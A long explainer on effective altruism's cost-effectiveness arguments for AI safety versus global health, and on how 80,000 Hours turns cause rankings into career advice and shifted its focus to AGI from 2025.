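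GiveWell's figures are estimates too. GiveWell (2021) explains that they are averages over past grants, rounded up to the nearest $500, and that costs rise as donors fill the cheapest gaps. The estimate for one grant for malaria medicine in Nigeria was about $3,500 per life saved, and for another in Togo it was $6,500. Another $1 billion would presumably cost more per life than the published averages. On the other hand, the people these programmes save are mostly small children with most of their lives ahead of them, whereas an average victim of extinction would lose perhaps 40 years. Both corrections are much smaller than the uncertainty about AI.

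People alive today also have no special reason to fear extinction more than other disasters of similar size. A nuclear war that killed five billion people would be more than half as bad for them as extinction, even if the survivors rebuilt everything. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, an EA Forum post, estimates that preventing such a war would cost $1,250 per life saved. It assumes that the chance of war within a century is 40 per cent and that $25 billion would remove 1 per cent of the risk. The author took the second assumption from work on biological risk because they knew of no estimate of how tractable nuclear risk is.

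Governments need less justification than donors do to spend money on these dangers. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending. They combine Toby Ord's estimates for the next century (10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war) and get a 17 per cent risk of a disaster that kills at least five billion people. If that risk is spread evenly over time, the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a disaster in the next decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

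They think the longtermist argument goes too far for a democracy, since it would require governments to impose extreme burdens on living people for tiny cuts in risk. The argument from present lives requires less sacrifice. In the $12,500 case, about 3,400 of the 80,000 people saved would be Americans, so a government that cared only about its own citizens would pay around $300,000 for each American saved. American agencies commonly value a life at more than $10 million when they assess regulations. The spending is well worth it by that standard, though a donor could still do more good by funding malaria nets.

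People who count only the living also have a reason to want advanced AI sooner. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that if new technology could greatly extend human life, delaying it would mean that people die waiting for it. About 60 million people die each year. If the technology would have saved all of them, a 16-month delay would lead to as many expected deaths among present people as a one-percentage-point increase in extinction risk. For a utilitarian who also counts future generations, Bostrom estimated that reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. A safety measure that slows AI down therefore needs a much stronger justification if only present people count, but research that makes AI safer without slowing it raises no such conflict.

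### How long the benefit lasts

The longtermist case depends on humanity lasting for many more centuries if it survives this one. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney begin the standard argument with the claim that technology has raised existential risk to worrying levels. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has argued in several papers that this claim weakens the conclusion it is supposed to support.

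His simplest model gives each century of human life a value v and the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is then:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

Suppose every century carries the same extinction risk r and has value v. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving it by f × r. Survival brings 1/r centuries in expectation, counting this one, so it is worth v/r. The gain is the product of the two, f × v, which doesn't depend on r. Removing all risk for a hundred years would therefore be worth one century of human life, however dangerous the world is. That is a great deal, but it isn't astronomical. People who fear a high risk in every century can't expect a large future to protect, because something else will probably destroy it soon.

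Longtermists reply that the danger is temporary. On this "time of perils" view, humanity gained the power to destroy itself before learning to control that power, but if it survives the next century or so, the risk will fall and stay low. Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate already implies something similar, since a humanity expected to last 10,000 centuries faces a risk of about one in 10,000 in each century. The difference this makes is clear if $1 billion again cuts the risk by 0.001 percentage points and each future century has ten billion lives.

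| What surviving this century would secure | Expected lives at stake | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| The lives of people now alive | 8 billion | $12,500 |
| A future with a 20% risk in every century | 50 billion | $2,000 |
| The same, but with a 1% chance that the risk soon falls to 1 in 10,000 | about 1 trillion | about $100 |
| A certain fall to 1 in 10,000 | 100 trillion | $1 |

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. He considers the suggestions that richer societies will spend more on safety, that settlements in space will protect us, and that humanity will grow wiser, and he finds none of them strong enough. Settlements, for instance, may come too late and would offer little protection from a hostile superintelligence. Longtermists can reply more specifically that a superintelligence that did what people wanted could help control every other danger. That may be right, but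 it makes the value of preventing an AI disaster depend on an optimistic forecast about AI.

As the third row shows, a donor can think Thorstad 99 per cent likely to be right and still get far more for her money from AI safety than from nets, provided the assumed effect is real. His argument therefore doesn't settle the matter, but it does show that most of the value comes from one hopeful scenario, which longtermists have to defend.

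In his work on the epistemic challenge, Christian Tarsney asks whether our predictable influence on the distant future fades faster than the value at stake grows. In his models, there is some chance each year that the difference we made is wiped out, either because another disaster ends humanity or because the world would have reached the better state anyway. If that chance is 1 per cent a year, our influence lasts 100 years on average. If it is 0.1 per cent, our influence lasts 1,000 years on average.

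With a steady population and the same 0.001 points per $1 billion, work on AI does more good per dollar than GiveWell's charities once its effect lasts about 180 to 290 years on average. That is far shorter than the million-year futures in the longtermist papers. If the effect is ten times weaker, the threshold rises to 1,800 to 2,900 years, and few people would claim they can predict that far ahead.

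Tarsney also models a civilisation that spreads through space, where the value at stake grows roughly with the cube of time. He concludes that the longtermist case looks strong if we simply maximise expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it then depends on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that grew out of the movement, released a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model in 2023 that lets people test such assumptions. It compares projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk by the healthy years of life they produce per dollar. Users give a range for each uncertain quantity, and the program repeatedly draws values from those ranges. For an existential-risk project, users set the chance that it has any effect, the chance that it makes matters worse, the size of the effect and how much of the future to count.

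In most runs such a project achieves nothing, and the rare runs in which it prevents a catastrophe account for nearly all of the average benefit. That average can be far above the figure for global health, but it drops steeply if the user counts only the next few generations or assumes that the risk stays high. The ranking also changes with attitudes to risk. A donor who especially dislikes wasting money will tend to prefer health or animal charities, while one who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcomes for the world may still choose to fund work on existential risk. The model makes these choices explicit, but its estimate for AI is no more reliable than the guess about a project's effect.

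### Cluelessness

A deeper worry is that we may not know whether our actions will help or harm the distant future. Even a shopping trip can change who meets whom, and so who is born for centuries afterwards. Greaves and MacAskill think such effects cancel out in expectation, since we have no more reason to expect good ones than bad ones. They say AI safety research is different because it has an intended effect, and it would be too pessimistic to think the research is no more likely to succeed than to backfire.

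Greaves and MacAskill themselves give a more troubling example of people who got it wrong. A longtermist in the Middle Ages might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and never thought of the scientific revolution. They answer that we should expect to be missing something too, but that a decision can be reasonable on the evidence available even if later generations think it foolish. They add that if no present project looked good enough, society could pay for research into better ones or save the money until one appeared.

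This defends the general method better than it defends particular bets on AI, which could do harm in concrete ways. Research that makes a model more reliable also makes it more useful, which may speed up the race to build stronger ones. Suppose a programme has a 60 per cent chance of lowering the risk by 0.001 points and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected benefit is a fifth of what it would be if the programme were certain to lower the risk, and the cost per present life rises from $12,500 to $62,500. A longtermist can still justify the programme at that cost because the future is so large. But if the odds are 40 to 60, the huge expected benefit becomes an equally huge expected harm, so the larger the future, the more it matters to judge correctly whether a programme lowers or raises the risk.

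Some philosophers think that evidence this poor doesn't justify a single probability, only a range. If nets do more good at some probabilities in the range and reducing AI risk does more at others, neither option is clearly better. Greaves and MacAskill reply that reducing AI risk does more good across the whole reasonable range. They calculate that nets would do more good if there were only 10¹⁴ lives to come, the risk from AI were 0.001 per cent and $1 billion removed only 0.001 per cent of that risk. They call this combination unreasonable, but admit that this judgement is contentious.

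### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Suppose you can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one. Most of us would save the thousand. Philosophers call taking the gamble fanaticism, and Karnofsky rejected something similar as Pascal's Mugging in 2012. Greaves and MacAskill consider the fanaticism objection one of the most plausible reasons their argument for longtermism might fail.

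Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe a problem with avoiding fanaticism. They imagine a series of gambles that starts with a certain, modest benefit. Each gamble after that has a very slightly lower chance of winning and a far larger prize. Someone who refuses the last gamble, which offers a tiny chance of an enormous prize, must at some step turn down an arbitrarily large increase in the prize because of an arbitrarily small drop in the odds. That also seems unreasonable, and no rival theory yet avoids both problems without other unacceptable consequences.

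Their other reply is that the probability is not that tiny for society as a whole in the case of AI. People wear helmets to guard against a one-in-a-million risk of death, about the risk of cycling 35 miles, and $1 billion for AI safety is supposed to cut the risk from AI by ten times as much, or one in 100,000. But a single donor's $10,000 would lower it by only one in ten billion, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that few everyday decisions depend on odds like that.

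She could fairly answer that many worthwhile acts look hopeless in isolation. A voter almost never decides an election, and we don't usually call voting fanatical. This answer works only if the donors together have a reasonable chance of succeeding, and it doesn't address the argument's other tiny probability, that the future is as enormous as the main estimate implies. A one-in-a-billion credence that humanity will fill the solar system is enough to produce Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of 10¹⁸ lives. Someone who distrusts such numbers can use 10¹⁴ instead, and AI safety still comes out ahead on their figures, but then she has to take Thorstad's objection much more seriously.

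### Improving the future as well as securing it

Humanity could survive and still have a bad future. An authoritarian government that built superintelligence first could use it to stop every rebellion and then hand power to an AI with the leader's goals. Greaves and MacAskill argued in 2021 that preventing this might matter as much to longtermists as preventing extinction. The case for preventing it also avoids a dispute in population ethics. Many people don't think it is bad if possible people never exist, but nearly everyone agrees that it is better for people who will exist to have good lives.

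MacAskill took this further in 2025 in a series of essays on "better futures". He treats the expected value of the future as the chance that we survive multiplied by how good the future is if we survive. Suppose the chance is 80 per cent, and the future would achieve only 10 per cent of the best possible value if we survived. Making survival certain would add 2 per cent of the best possible value. Making the future as good as it could be, at the same chance of survival, would add 72 per cent, or 36 times as much.

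The 10 per cent figure is the contentious part. MacAskill thinks a really good future is a narrow target because one serious moral mistake, such as mistreating conscious machines on a huge scale, could waste most of the value. An optimist would answer that people who survive and stay free to argue will correct their mistakes, so survival would achieve most of what matters. MacAskill doubts that they would converge on the right values without help, and he expects decisions about who controls advanced AI and what goals it has to be hard to reverse.

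The factor of 36 compares the size of two problems but doesn't measure how much anyone can do about either. A researcher who wants to stop an AI from killing people at least knows what outcome to prevent. Someone who tries to improve the values of a civilisation a thousand years from now has to predict which present decisions will last and know which values are better, so Tarsney's challenge applies more strongly to her work. The case for her work also depends much more on longtermism. People who care only about the living have good reason to fear extinction and to resist a dictator armed with AI, but very little reason to pay for a better civilisation after everyone alive today has died.

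## How the movement reasons from a cause to a job

The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours is named after the approximate length of a full career, at 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. Its staff judge jobs with the same kind of arithmetic they use to rank problems. They ask how pressing the problem is, how much the role lets someone contribute to solving it, and how good the person would be at the work, then multiply the answers.

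### Problem, contribution and fit

80,000 Hours' *80000 Hours Starter Guide* (2022) starts with the choice of a problem, moves on to effective solutions, and only then asks which careers have the most "leverage", or power to advance those solutions. Personal fit decides between the roles that remain. For a single year of work, the model is roughly:

impact = how pressing the problem is × how much the role contributes × personal fit

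Career capital includes the skills, contacts, credentials and savings that increase what a person can achieve later. A job that does little good now can therefore still be the right choice if it makes them far more useful for the next thirty years.

80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* defines fit as how productive someone would be in a job in the long run, divided by the average productivity of the other people likely to take it. Someone with a fit of 2 would be twice as productive as that average. Fit also multiplies career capital, because people who excel at something gain a reputation and meet other successful people.

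Because the factors are multiplied, one very low value can rule out a job, just as it can rule out a problem in the ITN framework. A person who can't do AI research at all contributes nothing as an AI researcher, however pressing the problem. 80,000 Hours' current guide, *How to find the right career for you*, scores a career as a whole by adding up a longer list of factors, but it still multiplies the factors for impact, and it advises people never to take a high-impact job they would be bad at.

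One study of expert performance found that the top 10 per cent of contributors in a field produce about half of the work, or five times the mean per person on average. The bottom 50 per cent produce only about 15 per cent, or 0.3 times the mean. If those figures held everywhere, AI research would have to be almost 17 times as valuable as operations work (the management, hiring and accounts that keep an organisation running) to justify being a poor researcher rather than an excellent operations manager. The gap is smaller in most ordinary jobs, and part of it is luck.

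It is also hard to predict one's fit for a job. The best method employers have, the structured interview, has a correlation of only 0.42 with later job performance, which accounts for less than a fifth of the variation between people. Unstructured interviews, which come closest to relying on intuition, have a correlation of 0.19. 80,000 Hours therefore recommends testing fit in steps that take progressively more time, starting with a few hours of reading, then some conversations with people in the field, then a project of one to four weeks, and only then an internship or a degree.

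Someone poorly suited to AI research can still work on AI risk in another role. Benjamin Todd told Qureshi (2026) in May that many organisations name operations as their biggest shortage, and that the field also badly needs people in communications, policy and government. Someone in this position could also switch to another problem. Todd thinks misalignment and loss of control are probably the most important and neglected risks, but he says there is also a lot to do about engineered pandemics, and that this work mainly needs engineers and people who can build companies. If her fit is 0.5 in AI research and 1.5 in pandemic work, she would do more good on pandemics unless an average AI researcher did more than three times as much good as an average person working on pandemics.

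*Effectiveness is a Conjunction of Multipliers*, a post on the EA Forum, uses the formula to argue that judgement matters more than total devotion. A person who works 60 per cent of the hours she could may keep 60 per cent of her impact, but one who misses one or two of the big factors may be left with less than 10 per cent. Multiplying estimates also compounds their errors. If each of three estimates could be too high by a factor of three, the product could be too high by a factor of 27.

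### What happens if someone else takes the job

If a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations had turned the job down, another surgeon would probably have taken it and saved many of the same patients. Her decision to take the job therefore probably saved fewer than 100 lives. This is the replaceability argument, one of the first ideas that 80,000 Hours became known for. In its crudest form, it implied that the direct impact of most jobs was close to zero. Some people also used it to excuse harmful jobs, arguing that somebody else would do the harm anyway.

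80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) retracted much of this. The replaceability argument shows that a person's true impact is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller, and even half of a large benefit is still large. For example, an AI safety organisation might offer a job to its best candidate, who would do 100 units of good in it. The numbers in this example are invented.

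| What the estimate takes into account | Good she adds by accepting |
|---|---|
| The runner-up would do the job equally well | 0 |
| The runner-up would do only 70 units of good | 30 |
| There is also a 30% chance that the post would stay empty | 51 |
| The runner-up, if not needed, does 40 units of good elsewhere | 79 |

In the third row, the organisation can expect 0.7 × 70 = 49 units without her, so she adds 51. In the last row, she also frees the runner-up for another job in the 70 per cent of cases where he would have taken hers, which adds 0.7 × 40 = 28. He may then displace someone else, and so on, so the 40 units must represent the net effect of the whole chain. To decide whether to accept, she still has to subtract the good she would do in her own next-best job.

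The last row assumes that she values what the runner-up does next, but *Replaceability with differing priorities* points out that she may not. If he leaves AI safety for a cause she considers unimportant, she is back to 51 by her own values. The post gives this as a reason to reconsider earning to give, since a donor decides where her own money goes.

80,000 Hours also argued that it is wrong to take a harmful job even if someone else would otherwise do it, just as it is wrong to shoot someone whom a hitman is about to shoot. It apologised for being slow to correct a misleadingly simple argument, which may have put people off valuable jobs, including some at 80,000 Hours. Its new advice was to ask an employer what it would do without you, or to use more reliable considerations such as career capital and fit.

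Counterfactuals still matter in Todd's advice. In EconTalk's *Making Your 80,000 Hours Count* (2026), he says that if Jeff Bezos hadn't built Amazon, somebody else would eventually have won the same market. He adds that at that scale, even making it happen slightly sooner could matter a great deal.

In AI safety, the value of taking a job depends largely on whether good candidates are scarce. In *We need you — yes, you — to pivot to work on AI safety*, a 2026 appeal to 80,000 Hours' podcast audience, Rodriguez says that many organisations can't grow as fast as they need to because they can't find the right people. She also warns applicants that they may hear nothing back. Both can be true because these organisations want people who already understand the field and can direct their own work. A candidate like that may be close to the bottom row of the table. The shortage is much weaker evidence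 of the value of a typical applicant, who may be easy to replace or may never get an offer.

### Dividing the work within a community

The formula treats each person separately, but effective altruists often choose jobs as members of a group that needs several kinds of worker. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* gives the example of Carlie and Dave, who can each do research or outreach.

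| | Good done in research | Good done in outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If there is plenty of room in both fields, both should do outreach, for a total of 7 + 4 = 11. But if the community needs only one person in each, Carlie should do outreach and Dave research, because 7 + 1 is more than 2 + 4. Dave is worse at research than at outreach, and worse at it than Carlie. Research is still his comparative advantage, because he gives up only 3 units by switching from outreach, while she would give up 5.

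This works only if people respond to one another. If Dave insists on outreach, Carlie does more good in research, where she adds 2 units instead of none. In the early days of 80,000 Hours, Todd and a colleague called Matt could talk it over, and they agreed that Todd would run the organisation and Matt would earn money to fund it. Earning money might have seemed the better choice for Todd if they hadn't considered what Matt could do.

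Hardly anyone has that much information about a whole movement. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* argues that such cases are rare and that the theory misleads people more often than it helps them. People also compare themselves with the wrong group. As *Comparative advantage in the talent market* explains, someone whose friends are all better at starting projects may still be unusually good at it by the movement's standards. 80,000 Hours advises readers to start with the job where they would do the most good individually, and to adjust only as far as they have evidence about everyone else. In its example, effective altruism attracts so many strong philosophers that a good one may be more useful doing something else.

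### Earning to give

Matt's choice is called earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. 80,000 Hours counts it as earning to give only if the job itself is harmless or better, and says that people typically donate 20 to 50 per cent of their salary. Earning to give became the organisation's most famous and most controversial idea.

80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* uses Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer at Google, as its main example. On a salary of $250,000, he could give away $125,000, which would almost cover the salaries of two charity directors at $65,000 each, and still have nearly twice a director's salary to live on. By late 2022, he and his wife, Julia Wise, had donated about $2 million over 13 years. Kaufman estimated that the half given to GiveWell's recommendations had saved about 200 lives.

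Replaceability was part of the original case for earning to give. Someone else might have taken a charity worker's job, but few people give away 30 per cent of their income, so a donor could be fairly sure that her money wouldn't otherwise have reached charity. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours considered this one of the weaker arguments by 2015. It preferred to stress that some people are much better at earning money than at charity work, and that a donor can move her money when a better cause appears.

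By the middle of the 2010s, the organisation had also concluded that AI safety lacked people more than money. Another version of the Carlie and Dave example helps explain why a large foundation matters so much. Suppose there are 30 Carlies and 30 Daves, and every charity worker costs $2. Each Carlie can either do 3 units of good as a charity worker or donate $4, and each Dave can either do 1 unit or donate $2. The best plan is for the Daves to donate $60 in total, which funds all the Carlies to do 90 units of good. If a foundation then offers $120, enough to employ all 60 people, the Daves should stop earning to give and become charity workers, which raises the total to 120 units. The arrival of Good Ventures similarly shifted the movement away from earning to give and towards charity work, although money never became unlimited.

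In September 2026, 80,000 Hours still listed earning to give under "Other top paths", separately from nine careers focused on AI. It says that earning to give typically isn't the best way to make an impact, but that many people should consider it, especially if they suit a high-earning job or are unsure which problems are most pressing. The collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange in 2022 had made the organisation more wary of people who set out to become extremely rich. Kaufman left Google that year to help build a system that looks for new pandemics in wastewater, and he now expects to do most of his good through his work.

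Some people can both work directly on a cause and donate. A commenter on *Why and how to earn to give* notes that some AI safety jobs pay well enough for the people in them to give tens of thousands of dollars a year.

### One comparison, with invented figures

Suppose an engineer with Kaufman's salary can either donate $125,000 a year to an AI safety organisation or work for it. The organisation would spend $150,000 a year on her salary and overheads, and it values an average employee's work as highly as a $400,000 donation. If she turns the job down, there is a 70 per cent chance that it hires an average employee and a 30 per cent chance that it hires nobody and keeps the money. All the figures for the organisation are assumptions to show the method.

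Without her, the organisation can expect 0.7 × ($400,000 − $150,000) = $175,000 of net value from the post. With her, it gets $400,000 × her fit, minus $150,000.

| Her personal fit | Yearly gain if she takes the job | Yearly gain if she donates | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −$125,000 | $125,000 | Donate |
| 1 | $75,000 | $125,000 | Donate |
| 1.5 | $275,000 | $125,000 | Take the job |

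On these figures, she breaks even at a fit of about 1.13, so she should move only if she expects to be at least 13 per cent better than the average employee. The threshold falls to 0.95 if the person she displaces would do another $100,000 worth of good elsewhere. Without that adjustment, it falls to 0.91 if donations become so plentiful that the organisation values the same work at $800,000.

To shorten the calculation, 80,000 Hours suggests that candidates ask an employer how large a yearly donation it would accept instead of hiring them. The answer is only a rough guide, and a manager who wants to be kind or needs the money may not answer honestly.

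### Building skills or starting now

Career capital is worth most to people who have a long time to use it. Todd's general advice on EconTalk is to explore, then build valuable skills, then use them on an important problem. Someone who spends ten years exploring and building skills will be too late if AI transforms the world in three years.

Todd told Qureshi that people should plan for three scenarios, ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau that lasts for decades. Several forecasters whose records he respects had told him in February that there was about a 10 per cent chance of AI starting to automate AI research in 2026. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance at 60 per cent by the end of 2028. If that happens, Todd thinks AI companies could each run the equivalent of ten million researchers, and perhaps make five years of progress in one. In the transcript published by 80,000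 Hours, he adds that extrapolating AI companies' revenue growth suggests AGI in three or four years. That is a weaker argument, because a company can sell a lot of software that still can't do most jobs.

He doesn't want everyone to base their plans on the earliest date. A senior government official has influence today and could lose it at the next election, while a new graduate has very little now but could have much more in a few years. For example, the graduate might have a choice between doing 1 unit of good a year starting now and training for four years to do 4 units a year after that.

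| Time until AGI | Graduate starts now | Graduate trains first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3 | 0 |
| 10 years | 10 | 24 |
| 30 years | 30 | 104 |

If she considers only the first two rows, she should train unless she is more than 82 per cent sure that AGI will arrive in three years. An official who already does 4 units a year, and could do 5 after the same training, should skip the training in both cases. With ten years left, the official would do 40 units by working now and 30 by training first.

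A year of work may matter more when AGI is close, because fewer people will have had time to prepare, and that would change the graduate's answer. If a year of work matters five times as much in the three-year case as in the ten-year case, she should start now if she thinks the three-year case is at least about as likely. Two people who agree on the forecast can still give her opposite advice if they disagree about how much more that year matters.

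The case for planning a career around a thirty-year timeline has weakened. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* notes that people with "long" timelines used to see no sign of AGI within 30 years, but many of them now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20. That still leaves time for a degree or a few years in government, but it makes spending 15 years preparing hard to justify.

*The career and the community* (2019) gives a different reason to build expertise outside the movement. A country might one day be ready for a political campaign led by effective altruists, but everyone in the movement who would have gone into politics might already have changed careers. 80,000 Hours later recommended politics, but the post suggests it may have missed other options. The movement could also lack the expertise it needs if AGI comes late and everyone has taken jobs that are useful only if it comes soon.

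### What a month's delay costs

Rodriguez has much less patience for preparation. She thinks AI companies could pass a point of no return within 12 to 18 months, and she asks people who could work on AI safety to make a plan this week and apply for several jobs before Christmas. She asks this even of people whose current work saves children's lives, though she says it is painful to ask them.

She takes her arithmetic from Claire Zabel, who leads the work at Coefficient Giving on projects that could help if little time is left. If 12 months remain and switching careers takes three, a person has nine useful months. If she waits a month, she has eight, so she has lost one-ninth of the good she could have done. (Rodriguez discloses that Coefficient Giving is one of 80,000 Hours' biggest funders and also funds some of the groups she recommends.)

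The calculation is correct, but the share depends heavily on the deadline.

| Months left | Useful months after a three-month switch | Share lost by waiting one month |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9 | 11% |
| 24 | 21 | 5% |
| 60 | 57 | 2% |
| 240 | 237 | 0.4% |

In every row she loses one month of AI safety work. The first row is more urgent only if that month is worth more than a month in the other rows, which is plausible if decisions made just before AGI are hard to reverse. The good she does in her old job while she waits partly offsets the loss. If she spends the month on small tests and finds a role in which she is more than an eighth more productive, she does more good in eight months than she would have done in nine.

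Rodriguez addresses people who already think superintelligence may be a year or two away, but many of her colleagues are less sure. When 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on AGI, it was cautious about when AGI would arrive. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, another episode of its podcast, the host reviews the year's evidence and finds it less decisive than it first looks, partly because AI models still struggle with messy real-world tasks.

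Zabel's calculation leaves out what a person gives up by leaving a career. Suppose someone who does 1 unit of good a month in global health quits and spends three months looking for an AI safety job, with a one in four chance of getting one. If she can return to her old job when the search fails, the new job has to do about 2.3 units of good a month for quitting to match staying over the 12 months after she quits. If she can't return, it has to do about 5.3. If she applies in the evenings and resigns only after she has an offer, the new job only has to do more good than her current one.

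If AGI is 15 years away, someone who found a safety job hasn't wasted her time, because the problem will still be there. But she may have the wrong kind of experience for it, since Zabel favours research that produces results quickly, policy that can move fast and pressure on AI companies. People who never found a job lose more. Rodriguez says that those who leave other causes can return once the danger has passed, but this is more true of a programmer than of an official who has resigned her post. Rodriguez also admits that a switch might not work out, and that 80,000 Hours' advisers reasonably often see people drop out when they realise how much work it takes.

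Todd recommends handling this kind of uncertainty with what he calls ABZ planning, as he explained on SuperDataScience's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* (2026). Plan A is the option that looks best, plan B is a nearby alternative, and plan Z is the fallback if everything goes wrong. For a nurse who wants to move into AI policy, plan Z might be six months of savings and a current nursing licence.

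## The published career guidance and training programmes

Someone who wants to apply this reasoning to her own career will probably start at the 80,000 Hours website, where the advice is free. The site still covers many problems, but since 2025 most of the organisation's new work has been about AI.

### What a newcomer finds

80,000 Hours directs new visitors first to its career guide, which teaches general principles for choosing a problem and a job. In April 2025, it planned to keep doing so, though it might mention AI safety earlier in the guide and add a second route for people already worried about AI (80,000 Hours, 2025). By September 2026, it had put an "AI careers" page next to the guide in its main menu, so visitors can now skip the general principles.

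Each problem profile covers how bad the problem is, who already works on it and what a newcomer could do. Two of the seven core problems, loss of control and extreme power concentration, are about AI. The other five are engineered pandemics, great power conflict, factory farming, global health and climate change. Including these five makes the site look broader than its current research is. The career reviews describe particular jobs and how to get into them.

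The podcast consists mostly of long interviews, and there is also a newer video programme. Its film about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, which had called itself "MechaHitler", got over three million views within a few months, according to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025. The job board lists vacancies at other organisations (its listings for OpenAI caused a separate dispute). A trial version of a personal portal recommends jobs and tracks applications.

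Readers can also apply for a call with an adviser. At the end of 2025 the four advisers aimed to hold about 300 calls in total in the next quarter, a little over one each per working day, which is enough for only a small share of the site's readers. The advisers favour applicants who want to work on the organisation's top problems, especially AI, and refer other promising applicants elsewhere.

Software can reach many more people. 80,000 Hours began testing a chatbot called AdvisorBot in late 2025, and a year later Rodriguez recommended its AI advisor as the best first step for anyone who wants to switch to AI safety. The user describes her background, and the program suggests roles and projects, then helps her keep to her plan. Rodriguez gives the example of Anca Florescu, who had spent about 15 years running operations at an education company, but one example isn't enough to judge how good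 the advice usually is.

### The AI careers it recommends

In September 2026 80,000 Hours listed nine career paths that focus on AI.

| Path | What the work involves |
|---|---|
| Governance and policy | Developing laws, standards and company rules, in government or at a think tank |
| Technical safety research | Finding ways to make AI systems do what people intend, and testing them for dangerous abilities |
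| Field-building | Running the courses, events and organisations that bring people into AI safety |
| AI security | Stopping criminals and foreign governments from stealing or tampering with powerful models |
| AI hardware | Learning how AI chips work, for example to advise on export controls |
| China-related safety and governance | Studying Chinese AI policy and helping Chinese and foreign experts to cooperate |
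| Macrostrategy research | Working out which large problems advanced AI will create and which to tackle first |
| Advocacy | Persuading the public, politicians and companies to take the risks seriously |
| Grantmaking | Deciding which people and projects a foundation should fund |

Only technical research, security and hardware clearly require a technical background. A lawyer, a teacher or a civil servant could do useful work in several of the others. An operations manager, a journalist or the founder of a new organisation can also work on AI risk through the site's "other top paths".

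The employers Rodriguez names include METR, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, which test how risky AI models are. Encode and the Secure AI Project push for strong state laws in America, and Nightingale and the Midas Project tell the public what AI companies are doing. She chose these groups because their work could help within a year or so. The full list of nine paths also includes slower work such as macrostrategy.

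### From many causes to one

The organisation ranked AI first for nine years before focusing most of its work on it. During that time the staff kept writing about other problems, and in 2024 only about 12 of the podcast's 38 main episodes were about AI.

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its "proactive effort" into helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It thought AGI was plausible by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also thought that people who started soon could still influence the laws and norms for AI, because governments had not yet settled them. In its view, too little work was being done on the risks, and an organisation with a large audience could help change that.

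80,000 Hours based the date on Metaculus forecasts, an analysis by the research group Epoch of what might limit the growth of AI, the views of people inside AI companies, and a review of the arguments by Zershaaneh Qureshi, who was about to join the staff. David Mathers, a commenter on the EA Forum, objected to the use of the Metaculus forecasts. The Metaculus question counts a system as AGI if it can pass tests of coding and general knowledge, assemble a complicated model car and imitate a person. It doesn't require the system to work on anything for days or weeks, as people do in most office jobs.

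Niel Bowerman, the chief executive, agreed that the question was a "mediocre proxy" and said he had included it to show how far forecasts had moved. Internally, his staff used a Google DeepMind definition that requires a system to match at least half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

The change affected some programmes much more than others.

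| Programme | Before | Plan from spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Podcast | About a third of episodes on AI in 2024 | About 80 per cent on AI |
| New articles | Many causes | Only subjects that matter for how AGI turns out |
| Job board | Staff looked for jobs in several causes | A higher bar for jobs unrelated to AI, and more automated selection in global health, climate and animal welfare |
| Advising | Already favoured people interested in AI | Much the same, with a higher bar for everyone else |
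| Headhunting | AI only | AI only |

The staff choose what to write about by asking how much the work would help AI go better. Subjects other than AI can qualify, and biosecurity often does because AI could make engineered pandemics easier to cause. Older articles on other causes stay online in less prominent places and will slowly go out of date unless somebody maintains them.

The career guide was an exception to 80,000 Hours' change of strategy. The organisation went ahead with the book because it was nearly finished and already had a publishing contract. It expected the book to get new readers thinking about the impact of their careers, which would also help its work on AI. Penguin Random House published the new edition in May 2026. The book is still about having a fulfilling career that does a lot of good, but it has two new chapters on AI, one on how it affects the job market and one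 on why it is the most pressing issue facing society.

### The argument over the 2025 decision

The announcement led to a long discussion on the EA Forum. Many of the critics already thought AI risk was important, and some worked on it. Their main complaint was that effective altruism was losing its best-known general careers adviser. One commenter, Rockwell, wanted 80,000 Hours to keep at least a small version of the old service and launch the AI work under another name. She pointed out that the organisation had spent thirteen years improving its advice, earning people's trust and moving up in search results, and that a newer group couldn't replace all this quickly.

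Another commenter, Jakob Lohmar, framed the complaint as an argument that 80,000 Hours should give career advice across causes, because somebody should and it is the obvious candidate. A commenter called Jason replied that the same argument works for AI, since somebody should give excellent advice on AI careers now and 80,000 Hours already has the staff. The question is then which gap another organisation could fill sooner, and which would do more harm while it stayed open.

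Cody Fenwick of 80,000 Hours said the staff had considered a separate website and might still build one. But they had to decide how to use their existing staff and site, and the site did not show how urgent they thought AI was. Arden Koehler, who ran the web team, added that setting up a new organisation would take a lot of time. She also thought being impartial between causes meant telling readers which problem seemed most pressing. Their answers explain well why the staff should work on AI, but are less convincing about why that work needed the old name, which was valuable largely because people with no interest in AI had come to trust it.

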